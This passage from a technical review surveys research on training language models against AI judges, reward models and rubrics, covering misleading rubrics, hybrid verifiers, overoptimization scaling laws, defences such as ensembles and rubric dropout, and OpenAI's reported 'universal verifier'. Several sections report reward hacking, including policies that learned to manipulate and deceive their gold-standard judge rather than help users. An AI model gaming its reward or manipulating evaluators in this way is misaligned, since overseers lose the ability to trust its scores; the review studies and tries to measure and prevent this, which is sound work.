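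### Rubrics that mislead the judge

A rubric can also make a judge less accurate. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested this on pairs of responses in which the worse one had the more attractive style. Two small judges had to choose the better response, with and without a rubric written by their own base model. On average the rubric made little difference, lowering one judge's accuracy from 50.3% to 48.3% and raising the other's from 61.0% to 62.4%.

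These averages combine large effects in both directions. GPT-5 rated five rubrics for each pair, and the researchers compared the good rubrics with the bad ones on the same 300 pairs.

| Judge's base model | No rubric | Poor rubric | Good rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 39.6% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 49.3% | 74.7% |

GPT-5 rated a rubric partly by how well it separated the better response from the worse one. The ratings therefore depend on knowing which response is better, and nobody knows that when using a rubric on a new question. The drop in accuracy with poor rubrics is still a danger, because a vague or irrelevant criterion can lead a judge to the wrong response when it would have chosen correctly by itself.

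Kawabata and Sugawara trained a rubric writer and a judge to avoid such rubrics, using only pairs of responses with a known preference. They measured the judge's margin, which is the log probability it gives to the better response minus the log probability it gives to the worse one. Suppose the judge gives the better response a probability of 0.6 without a rubric, which is a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 increases the margin to 1.39 and counts as helpful. A rubric that lowers the probability to 0.3 reduces the margin to −0.85 and counts as misleading. A rubric that lowers the probability to 0.55 is neither, because the judge still prefers the better response.

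The rubric writer learned to prefer the most helpful rubric for each pair of responses over the most misleading one. The judge learned to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before choosing a response. If it labels the rubric misleading, the system runs it again without one. Over four benchmarks, this method raised the Tulu3 judge's average from 55.0% to 58.3% and the Qwen3 judge's from 74.7% to 78.5%. With rubrics from a model four times larger, the Tulu3 judge's average was much higher, at 70.4%, while the Qwen3 judge's was about the same, at 78.4%.

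The good results from self-written rubrics in *Compute as Teacher* seem to conflict with these findings, but the difference may be due to the information the rubric writer had. Jayalath and colleagues found that a Llama policy reached 0.38 with rubrics based on the combined answer and 0.34 with rubrics based on the question alone. Gunjal and colleagues found a similar gap between rubrics written with and without a reference answer. In both studies, a model that was given a good answer wrote rubrics about as useful for training as the doctors'. Having a good answer to work from may therefore matter more than whether a person or a model writes the rubric.

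### Comparing the last line with an expert's answer

Some questions have a short, agreed answer, but a program still can't check responses by matching their wording to it. For example, an exam question quotes the philosopher Laozi's claim that one can know the world without leaving the door, and asks what is wrong with it. The expert's answer is that the claim "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding", which a student could express in many other words.

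Su and colleagues built the small reward model that learned from a larger judge's verdicts to compare such answers, and collected about 570,000 exam questions with expert answers. The reward model sees the question, the reference answer and the last line of the policy's answer. If p(1) and p(0) are the probabilities it gives to "match" and "no match", the soft reward is

r = p(1) / (p(0) + p(1))

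The newer formula fixes a problem in the 2025 version by Su and colleagues, which could reward a rejected answer more than an accepted one. That version set the reward to p(1) when the model's output was 1, and to 1 − p(0) when it was 0. With p(1) = 0.54 and p(0) = 0.36, for instance, it would have given 0.54 to an accepted answer and 0.64 to a rejected one. The newer formula gives a reward of 0.6.

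The table shows the share of correct answers after training a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The exams covered 48 university subjects, and the mathematics questions came from schools. Before training, the policy scored 15.0% on the exams and 43.4% on the mathematics questions.

| Source of the reward | Exams, yes or no | Exams, soft | Mathematics, yes or no | Mathematics, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
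| Exact match | 22.6% | – | 58.9% | – |
| Large judge (72 billion parameters) | 25.5% | 27.0% | 63.9% | 63.3% |
| Small reward model (7 billion) | 25.0% | 30.3% | 64.8% | 64.0% |

Both models were better sources of reward than exact matching. Soft rewards helped on the exams, but on mathematics they did slightly worse than yes-or-no rewards. In a sample of 3,000 mathematics answers, only about 9% of the soft rewards were between 0.1 and 0.9, so the two kinds of reward differed little.

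As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 exam questions, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% for the policy trained with the reward model, but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% for the policy trained with exact matching. Exact matching gives no reward to a correct answer worded differently from the reference, so longer training on it may push the policy towards whatever phrasing matches.

Unfortunately, the large judge model used to train the reward model also graded these tests. On 500 answers, its verdicts matched people's 92.9% of the time, but only 89.1% in the applied sciences, which include medicine. The experts' exam answers averaged about four words, so this agreement is weak evidence about longer answers. On separate tests, mostly with numerical or multiple-choice answers, the reward model beat exact matching by only 1.0 points in mathematics and 2.3 in general subjects. On the exams,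 a policy trained with a different algorithm had beaten exact matching by 3.7 points.

The reward model also worked badly with another policy. When Su and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on school mathematics, it scored 49.3% with exact matching and 49.6% with the large judge. With the small reward model, it scored only 40.6% using soft rewards and 23.1% using yes-or-no rewards. The reward model had been trained on a Qwen policy's answers, and DeepSeek-Math may write its last lines differently.

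This method tests whether a model with a reference answer can replace an exact-match program. Like any outcome reward, it leaves the reasoning unchecked.

### Combining an exact checker with a reward model

An exact checker tends to reject right answers, while a reward model tends to accept wrong ones. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, compared the two on 750 answers to mathematics problems whose known answers are hard for a program to match, for example because a list can appear in a different order. The best checker accepted 68% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. A reward model for mathematics, at its most lenient setting, accepted 92% of the right answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. The measure J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, is 0.68 for the checker and 0.45 for the reward model.

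Their method, HERO, lets the checker decide the main part of the reward and the reward model only the details. Within each group of answers, it separates those the checker accepts from those it rejects. Let q be the position of an answer's reward-model score among the answers on its side, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The reward before a final adjustment is

- 1 − β + 2βq if the checker accepts the answer
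- −α + 2αq if the checker rejects it.

The team usually set α and β to 0.05 or 0.1. Suppose the checker accepts two answers that the reward model scores at 8 and 3, and rejects two that it scores at 6 and 1. With α = β = 0.05, the accepted answers get rewards of 1.05 and 0.95, and the rejected ones get 0.05 and −0.05. The rejected answer that scored 6 therefore still gets a lower reward than the accepted one that scored 3. HERO then multiplies the rewards by a larger factor on problems where the reward model's scores vary more.

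The method also lets the policy learn from a group in which the checker rejects every answer, where a yes-or-no reward would give every answer an advantage of zero. But the ranking in such a group depends only on the reward model. If training divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO originally did, even differences of a few hundredths become full-sized advantages, so the narrow range no longer limits the harm from a bad ranking.

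Tao and colleagues trained a small Qwen policy on 2,000 problems that were easy to verify, 2,000 that were hard to verify, or 1,000 of each. "Hard to verify" means that a known answer exists but the checker failed to match it to a model's answer, so the hard set could also include problems that the model simply got wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 48.2% on the easy-to-verify tests and 47.1% on the hard-to-verify ones.

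| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| | Exact checker | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| | Exact checker | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| Both | Reward model | 55.1% | 54.0% |
| | Exact checker | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| | HERO | 58.8% | 64.1% |

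HERO did best in every case, and its lead was largest on hard-to-verify tests after training on easy-to-verify problems. GPT-4o, which took no part in training, marked the hard-to-verify tests against known answers, so those results are fairly independent of the reward. With hard-to-verify training problems, HERO beat the reward model by less than three points on either kind of test, because the checker accepted few answers and gave little guidance. However, a weaker policy gained most from training on the hard-to-verify problems, so the best choice of training problems may depend on the policy.

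Adding the two rewards together worked much less well. The best of three weightings scored 58.7% when the training and test problems were both easy to verify. Replacing the reward model in HERO with one about ten times larger barely changed the results, so how the two rewards are combined seems to matter more than the size of the reward model.

In a separate comparison, the team trained with the reward model alone for longer. On hard-to-verify problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, while the policy's accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, then almost to zero. On easy-to-verify problems, accuracy settled at about 80%. The reward model had been trained on problems with checkable answers. The collapse is a clear case of reward hacking, and the table's figures for the reward model presumably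 come from before such a collapse.

### A language model that judges the whole solution

*RLLM*, another Meta project, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, compared three sources of reward for mathematics: reward models trained on human preferences, which output only a number; an exact checker with reference answers; and a generative reward model, or judge, that reads the whole solution.

To train the main judge, a model with 32 billion parameters, the team collected 18,774 solutions from the policy, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. A larger model marked each solution right or wrong, and the judge received a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched that mark. The team then trained the policy on 3,000 problems and tested it on five mathematics contests with easily checked answers. The policy scored 35.2% before this training.

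| Source of the reward | Easy-to-verify training problems | Hard-to-verify training problems |
|---|---|---|
| Human-preference reward model | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Exact checker with reference answers | 39.6% | 35.7% |
| Trained judge without reference answers | 41.2% | 43.4% |
| Trained judge with reference answers | 40.9% | 43.2% |

Training with the judge worked only slightly better than training with the exact checker on easy-to-verify problems. On hard-to-verify problems, the judge produced its largest improvement, while the exact checker produced almost none. The policies trained on hard-to-verify problems also took a physics test with answers such as equations, which OpenAI's o3 marked. The policy scored 15.6% before training, 16.0% after training with the exact checker, 16.9% with the best human-preference model, 18.8% with the judge, and 19.4% with the judge when it had reference answers.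 The training judge marked neither the contests nor the physics test, so exploiting its particular weaknesses would not have raised these scores.

The comparison also favours the judge because it was about four times larger than the human-preference models and had been trained on this policy's own solutions. When the reward came from a Llama judge about the same size as those models, with no special training, the policy scored 35.7% on the contests, no better than with the human-preference models. Writing out its reasoning therefore doesn't by itself make a language model a better source of reward.

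Accuracy on a fixed test also poorly predicted how useful a judge was in training. Reference answers raised the trained judge's accuracy from 81% to 92%, but the policy did no better in the contests. The top human-preference model on a public leaderboard did slightly worse than a specialised mathematics model. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained judges on solutions from other models. These judges became more accurate on solutions of that kind but did not improve the policy further, which is consistent with the trouble Su and colleagues' reward model had with DeepSeek-Math.

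The policy improved from 35.2% to 38.8% even when the judge was an untrained copy of itself. That copy judged only 57% of solutions correctly, on a set where guessing would get about 50%. A run with random rewards would help show how much of the gain came from the copy's verdicts. Training the copy to judge raised its accuracy by just 0.3 points, and the policy trained with that judge reached 37.8%.

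For open-ended requests, the team had the untrained copy compare pairs of the policy's answers. Training on 1,000 such requests raised the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, from 37.5% to 43.9%. Training with the best human-preference model gave 43.0%. On a set of harder requests, training with the copy raised the policy's win rate from 6.4% to 8.5%, while training with the two human-preference models lowered it to 6.0% and 4.3%. In creative writing, training with one of those two models gave 15.8%, and training with the copy gave 14.7%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 graded these tests. Neither had supplied the reward, but the tests have no right answers to compare against, so answers that suited a taste the graders share with the training judge would score higher even if they were no better.

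## Controlled experiments on training against an imperfect judge

To detect reward hacking, researchers need a measure of quality besides the reward. People could mark the answers at every stage, but that would cost too much to repeat over many training runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a large reward model stand in for the people:

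1. The large model, which serves as the gold-standard judge, picks the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. A smaller reward model learns to predict these choices.
3. A policy learns to earn high scores from the smaller model.
4. Both models score the policy's answers as training goes on.

The gold-standard judge had 6 billion parameters, and the smaller reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. The difference in size imitates real training, where a reward model only roughly captures people's judgement.

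### A score that rises and then falls

In these experiments, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula describes the gold-standard score in reinforcement learning, counted from its starting level:

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the original policy. A higher α means faster improvement, and a higher β means an earlier decline. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

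With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold-standard score peaks at 1.8 points above its starting value when d = 4.5, and returns to that value when d = 12.2. Lowering β to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.1 points and moves it to d = 10.3. Larger reward models had a lower β and almost the same α, so a policy could train on them for longer and reach a higher peak. In tests that varied the amount of training data, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

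Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the policy starts to write answers unlike those the smaller reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may have been better in the training data, but they stop being better beyond a certain length. Random errors in the reward model's scores can't easily explain the fall. If each score were the gold-standard score plus unrelated noise, training would partly select for lucky errors, but the policy's answers should still improve on average.

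A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. The larger policy was therefore no quicker to exploit the reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and that their formulas may fail for models that can.

The basic pattern also holds for newer models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold-standard model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its revised formula accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

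### Judges that reason and judges that do not

The reward models in the original experiments output only a number. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used the same design to test whether a judge that reasons before scoring is a safer source of reward (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026).

Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b. It gave about 164,000 answers to general requests a score from 0 to 9, and the team used these scores to train judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges learned to output a score directly. Others first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

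1 − (s′ − s)² / 81

where s is the gold-standard score and s′ the judge's. A score that was 3 points off therefore earned 8/9 of the full reward.

The team then trained three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, on about 117,000 other requests. Each run lasted up to 1,200 steps, or about five days. The reward was the judge's expected score, and the gold-standard judge assessed the policies on 1,000 requests that they hadn't trained on.

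The table shows how closely some of the judges agreed with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test of 738 examples, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The last column gives the result of using each judge to train policies.

| Judge | Parameters | Agreement | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 14 billion | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| No reasoning, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 14 billion | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
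| Reasoning, without the imitation stage | 8 billion | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, with the imitation stage | 4 billion | 85.9 | High gold-standard scores |
| Reasoning, with the imitation stage | 8 billion | 89.3 | High gold-standard scores |

Agreement with the gold-standard judge on the fixed test did not predict the result of training. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold-standard judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but policies trained against it ended with near-perfect scores from their own judge and falling scores from the gold-standard judge. Larger judges without reasoning raised the peak gold-standard score and delayed the fall, but none prevented it.

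The amount of reasoning also mattered. The 8-billion-parameter judge in the last row wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per answer. Policies trained against versions that imitated shorter reasoning, of about 200 and 43 tokens, generally had lower gold-standard scores, and reward hacking was worst with the 43-token version. Policies trained against the smallest judge (1.7 billion parameters) eventually got worse even when that judge used full reasoning.

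The results so far favour judges that reason, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers that the gold-standard judge had scored highly, they found that the policies had learned to deceive that judge too. All 100 answers they inspected from one policy used the same strategy, which manipulated the judge instead of helping the user. The gold-standard scores had risen slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then rose sharply, probably because the policies had discovered such strategies. Experimenters would have missed this if they had stopped at step 600, or mistaken it for success if they had looked only at the scores.

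Adding a warning about the strategy to the gold-standard judge's instructions didn't help. The strategy also worked on a different model, GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On that benchmark, the Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons, although the policies trained from the two Qwen models did less well. A Llama policy trained on a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard requests, close to OpenAI's o3.

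One possible explanation is that the reasoning judges learned the gold-standard judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so that whatever fooled them also fooled the gold-standard judge. This would fit the third row of the table, where policies trained against a judge that was itself trained without the gold-standard judge's reasoning fooled only that judge. If so, both kinds of judge failed as training targets, but the gold-standard score exposed only one of the failures.

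### Whether the gold-standard judge is only another model

A gold-standard judge is itself a language model, so a fall in its score might reflect its own biases. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a constant bias can't make the gold-standard judge's score fall while the training judge's score rises. If the gold-standard judge always gives 5 points too few, its curve is 5 points lower but has the same shape.

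They accept that the argument fails if the gold-standard judge's errors change as the policy changes. That seems to have happened in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, where the judge increasingly overrated the policy's answers. A falling gold-standard score is therefore fairly good evidence of reward hacking, but a rising score is weak evidence of better answers unless someone also reads them.

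An answer key can replace the gold-standard judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school word problems. The reward came from judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the known answer. Wang used the known answers only to measure accuracy on 200 problems held out from training. The table shows five of the 12 pairings of policy and judge.

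| Policy | Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy at step 150 | Answers accepted before | Answers accepted at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | OLMo 2, 1 billion | 33% | 2% | 62% | 100% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33% | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 61% | 61% | 66% | 78% |

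The judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell, so the divergence doesn't depend on a second model's opinion. The training could have been too short to improve either policy, so Wang repeated it with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy then gained 5.4 percentage points, which suggests that the judges had caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the answer key. This could explain why it didn't improve under the best judge, but not why it got so much worse under the others.

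The errors that got through were often simple. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then added them to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored this answer 0.82.

Most open-ended questions have no answer key, so in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for medical and science questions. They counted a credited criterion as a mistake only if all three models rejected it. Each model agreed with expert graders about as much as people agree with each other on similar tasks.

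The team looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The policy trained on the weaker judge also did worse on doctors' rubrics from HealthBench, which were not used in training. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained on the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

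The most common mistake, at about a third of the total, was giving full credit when an answer met only one of several requirements in a criterion. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. This similarity is a reason to doubt that a panel of models would catch every kind of error, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may share weaknesses with the judges it checks. Models shared errors in the test with Lean labels, where the four commercial models misjudged the same 26 proofs.

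The panel's preference also depended on whether it used the rubrics. Its three models preferred the policy trained on the stronger medical judge to the original model in 85.8% of cases when they compared answers using the rubrics, but preferred the original in 78.4% when they compared answers without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 less accurate and 2.91 less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, so the policy could score higher by adding material. A gold-standard judge will not detect this problem if it uses the same incomplete rubric as the training judge.

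Another way to address the objection is to deliberately add known biases to the training judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that does this, so experimenters can see whether a policy exploits a bias without relying on a stronger model to discover it. But a planted bias may be easier to find than a natural one, so such tests are better for studying how hacking starts than for estimating how often it occurs.

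### What accuracy on a fixed test predicts

These experiments seem to disagree about whether a more accurate judge is safer, but they compared judges with different gaps in accuracy. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger judge agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria for medical answers produced before training, against 82.9% for the weaker judge, and the stronger was clearly the better source of reward. Liu and colleagues compared judges only a few points apart, and accuracy on the test did not predict which was the better source of reward.

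Wang's results lie in between. Wang measured each judge's accuracy before training as the chance that it scored a right answer above a wrong one. Over the 12 pairings, more accurate judges tended to be fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69). But judges with similar accuracy could still have very different outcomes. For the smaller policy, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters started at 88.5%, 84.2% and 82.9% accuracy. Late in training, they accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of its wrong answers, respectively.

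A fixed test can therefore rule out a poor judge but can't reliably show which of two good ones is better. It may also miss ties between answers, so *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures both the judge's accuracy and how often it gives every answer in a group the same reward.

### Between a random reward and the answer key

A policy can make a real gain in accuracy without learning from the judge. Qwen models, which many of these experiments use, can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore compared several rewards on the same policy, including a random reward as a floor and one based on the answer key as a ceiling.

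The judge was a model with 26 billion parameters, built by FuturixAI, where both researchers work. It reads a solution and gives the probability p that the final answer is right, without writing out any reasoning. To reduce the effect of the order in which the options "correct" and "incorrect" appear, the system asks in both orders and averages the results. It then calibrates the average with

r = σ(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

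where σ is the same function as in the pairwise loss. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a and b on 1,024 marked answers from other models and got a = 1.036 and b = −0.556. A raw probability of 0.8 becomes a reward of 0.71, and 0.5 becomes 0.36. The values stayed fixed during training.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on 5,584 competition problems. The table shows its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

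| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training with the calibrated judge beat training with a random reward by 4 points and matched training with the answer key, although the judge had no access to reference answers. This is good evidence that a judge's rewards can improve a policy. It's weaker evidence that calibration helps, because the ordinary judge went through the same calibration procedure and also beat the random reward, by 2.7 points. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges could be chance.

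During training, the calibrated judge's probabilities differed from the share of answers that were right by an average of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. On average, it slightly underrated the policy's answers throughout, and the gap didn't widen, so there was no sign of reward hacking.

The judge was overconfident on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another copy of the policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the original had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge rated answers to these problems 28% likely to be right on average, but only 17% were. The trained copy reached 74.1% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for training on the same problems with the answer key, though this difference too could be due to chance.

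If every reward were too high by the same amount, the excess would cancel out in group-relative training, so the larger problem was probably that right and wrong answers got similar rewards. In this run, the reward also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error. If the judge gave an answer a 0.2 chance of being right and placed the first error halfway through, the reward was 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4. Right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, compared with a gap of 1 when answers are scored with the answer key.

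Partial credit worked better when added to the answer key. A policy that got full reward for right answers and partial credit for wrong ones reached 75.7%, the best result on the hard problems, though the margin was not significant.

The main experiment had one small policy, one run per reward and only 100 steps, whereas the deception that Liu and colleagues found appeared after about 700. Wang's judges were also calibrated before training, yet policies exploited them within 50 steps in most pairings. The judge's size relative to the policy doesn't explain the difference, because Wang's 7-billion-parameter judge was about 15 times as large as the smaller policy, a ratio similar to Agnihotri and Kapoor's. A likely explanation is that Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one 95.6% of the time on the policy's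 own answers, compared with 88.5% for Wang's judge before training. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies used different problems.

A judge can also lose its calibration when the answers change. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred marked answers to hard problems, but they haven't tested this in training. On programming answers, recalibrating with a hundred new labels reduced the judge's calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

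### Stopping early

The simplest defence is to stop training before the gold-standard score declines. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original policy, which has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the gold-standard score level off earlier but didn't raise it at any given distance from the original policy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the penalty didn't prevent reward hacking by policies trained on judges without reasoning.

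Stopping at the right time is difficult because the training judge's score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop that needs no other judge. They have the policy write answers given the rubric, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In all four main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The signal could keep a developer from training too long, but it can't raise the panel's peak score, and it would not reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

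### Retraining the judge on its own mistakes

A developer can also look for a reward model's mistakes before a policy does. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, proposed a method called REFORM, which works as follows:

1. A model trained to write good answers produces one token by token. At each point, the method considers the five likeliest tokens and favours the one that the reward model scores lowest.
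2. A model trained to write bad answers does the same, except that the method favours the tokens that score highest.
3. The method keeps a good answer if the reward model ranks it below a known bad one, and a bad answer if it ranks above a known good one.
4. The reward model trains again from scratch on the old data plus these answers with the correct ranking.

On one set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, this added about 4,250 pairs to the original 42,537. The new reward model was less easily misled on average when the researchers padded answers, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, although it did slightly worse when they put harmful words in capitals. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7%, and on a second set from 68.8% to 67.0%, but with 512 test pairs in each set, those losses could be due to chance. When the researchers trained the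 existing reward model further instead of starting again, accuracy on the second set fell to 51.5%, close to guessing.

Policies trained on the new reward model gave answers that Gemini rated somewhat less harmful. But Pathmanathan and Huang stopped that training early and did not track a gold-standard score over a long run. Their tests therefore show that the reward model resists some known tricks, but not that it delays reward hacking. The method also assumes that the first model's answers are good and the second's are bad, which an expert would have to confirm for a subtle proof.

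### Ensembles and changing rubrics

Another defence is to combine several reward models, hoping that they make different mistakes. If three models score an answer 9, 8 and 3, the average is 6.7, but a cautious developer could use the lowest score, so that a policy needs a high score from all three. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles in the gold-standard design and found that they reduce overoptimization. Ensembles can't help with an answer that every member overrates, and Gao and colleagues point out that reward models tend to be substantially correlated.

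Yang and colleagues get some of the same benefit from a single judge by changing the rubric. At each training step, their method removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria and scores all answers to the same question on the rest, so the policy isn't rewarded for any one criterion every time. If two criteria are nearly the same, removing each with a probability of one half still leaves at least one three times out of four. A second version therefore removes similar criteria together.

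In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged an 8-billion-parameter policy during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, provided the gold-standard scores. On science questions, the ordinary policy's gold-standard score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 16.4 points for a policy trained with half the judging criteria removed at each step. Over the last 200 steps, the policy trained with fewer criteria averaged 57.4%, and the ordinary policy averaged 50.4%. On medical questions, the improvement was only 2 points. Removing criteria requires no extra judging, but it slows the decline without stopping it.

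### Refreshing the labels

All these defences leave the judge unchanged while the policy moves on. A developer can instead collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model, as DeepSeek did in its training loop, where meta-verification also guards against invented faults. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold-standard score should rise by

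β d log k

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round that covers a distance of 12.2 produces no net gain. Four rounds covering about 3 each would gain 1.7 points per round, or 6.8 in total.

That is a prediction, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must break down if the rounds become too short. It also assumes the source of the new labels remains reliable. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, fresh labels from the gold-standard judge would have rewarded the deceptive answers, so the new labels would have had to come from people or from a check that the policy couldn't deceive.

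## Reports from AI laboratories and from newly solved problems

Training a leading model with an AI judge demonstrates that the method can run at full scale, which small experiments cannot establish. It seldom reveals how much the judge contributed, because a new model usually combines fresh data, more computing power and several changes to training, and laboratories rarely repeat their largest runs without one of these. Laboratories also keep many details from competitors.

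### OpenAI's "universal verifier"

In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said that olympiad problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time. One obstacle was grading the long proofs a model writes in training. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*. The next month, an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad without tools.

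Press reports soon suggested how OpenAI had worked around the shortage of markers. The Information published *Why ‘Universal Verifiers’ Are OpenAI’s Secret Weapon*. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* described a verifier that automatically rates a model's answers, even in creative writing, and linked it to the olympiad model. In these accounts, one language model grades another's answers by using various sources to research them. The verifier would then be a judge with a search tool, and its grades would serve as the reward.

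Sceptics found this underwhelming because researchers had used language models as judges for years. As they understood it, OpenAI gave the judge more computing power, information and tools than the policy had, then trained the policy to satisfy the judge. They acknowledged that the journalists might have misunderstood the method or missed a detail that makes it work better than it sounds.

They also doubted that olympiad proofs are a good test of a universal method. Anyone with enough patience can translate a proof into a formal language and have a computer check it. A policy might therefore succeed by learning an informal version of a proof checker, which would be little use for judging a business plan. The reply was that OpenAI had only meant "hard to verify" compared with a numerical answer, and that experts do take a long time to mark a proof of several pages. Both points seem right.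 The olympiad result suggests that training can work without an answer key when experts agree on what a good answer is, but it's weak evidence about questions on which they disagree.

OpenAI's researchers have confirmed the general idea but not the details. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Sheryl Hsu of the olympiad team said that "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" had contributed a lot to the result. She said OpenAI was applying the team's methods beyond mathematics, but that they were not in GPT-5. Neither she nor her colleague Alexander Wei explained how the grading worked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher reveals details of new AI model with potential performance leap*, OpenAI said it had optimised the model "very little" for the olympiad. Another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, said the same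 training system had helped produce ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest.

These statements don't show how much the grading mattered. The olympiad model also worked on the problems for hours, compared with minutes for earlier models, and Hsu said the extra time had brought surprising gains. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Noam Brown added that the system did a lot of computing in parallel, with a "multi-agent component" that he would not describe in detail. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to compare the model with one that had the same thinking time but a different reward.

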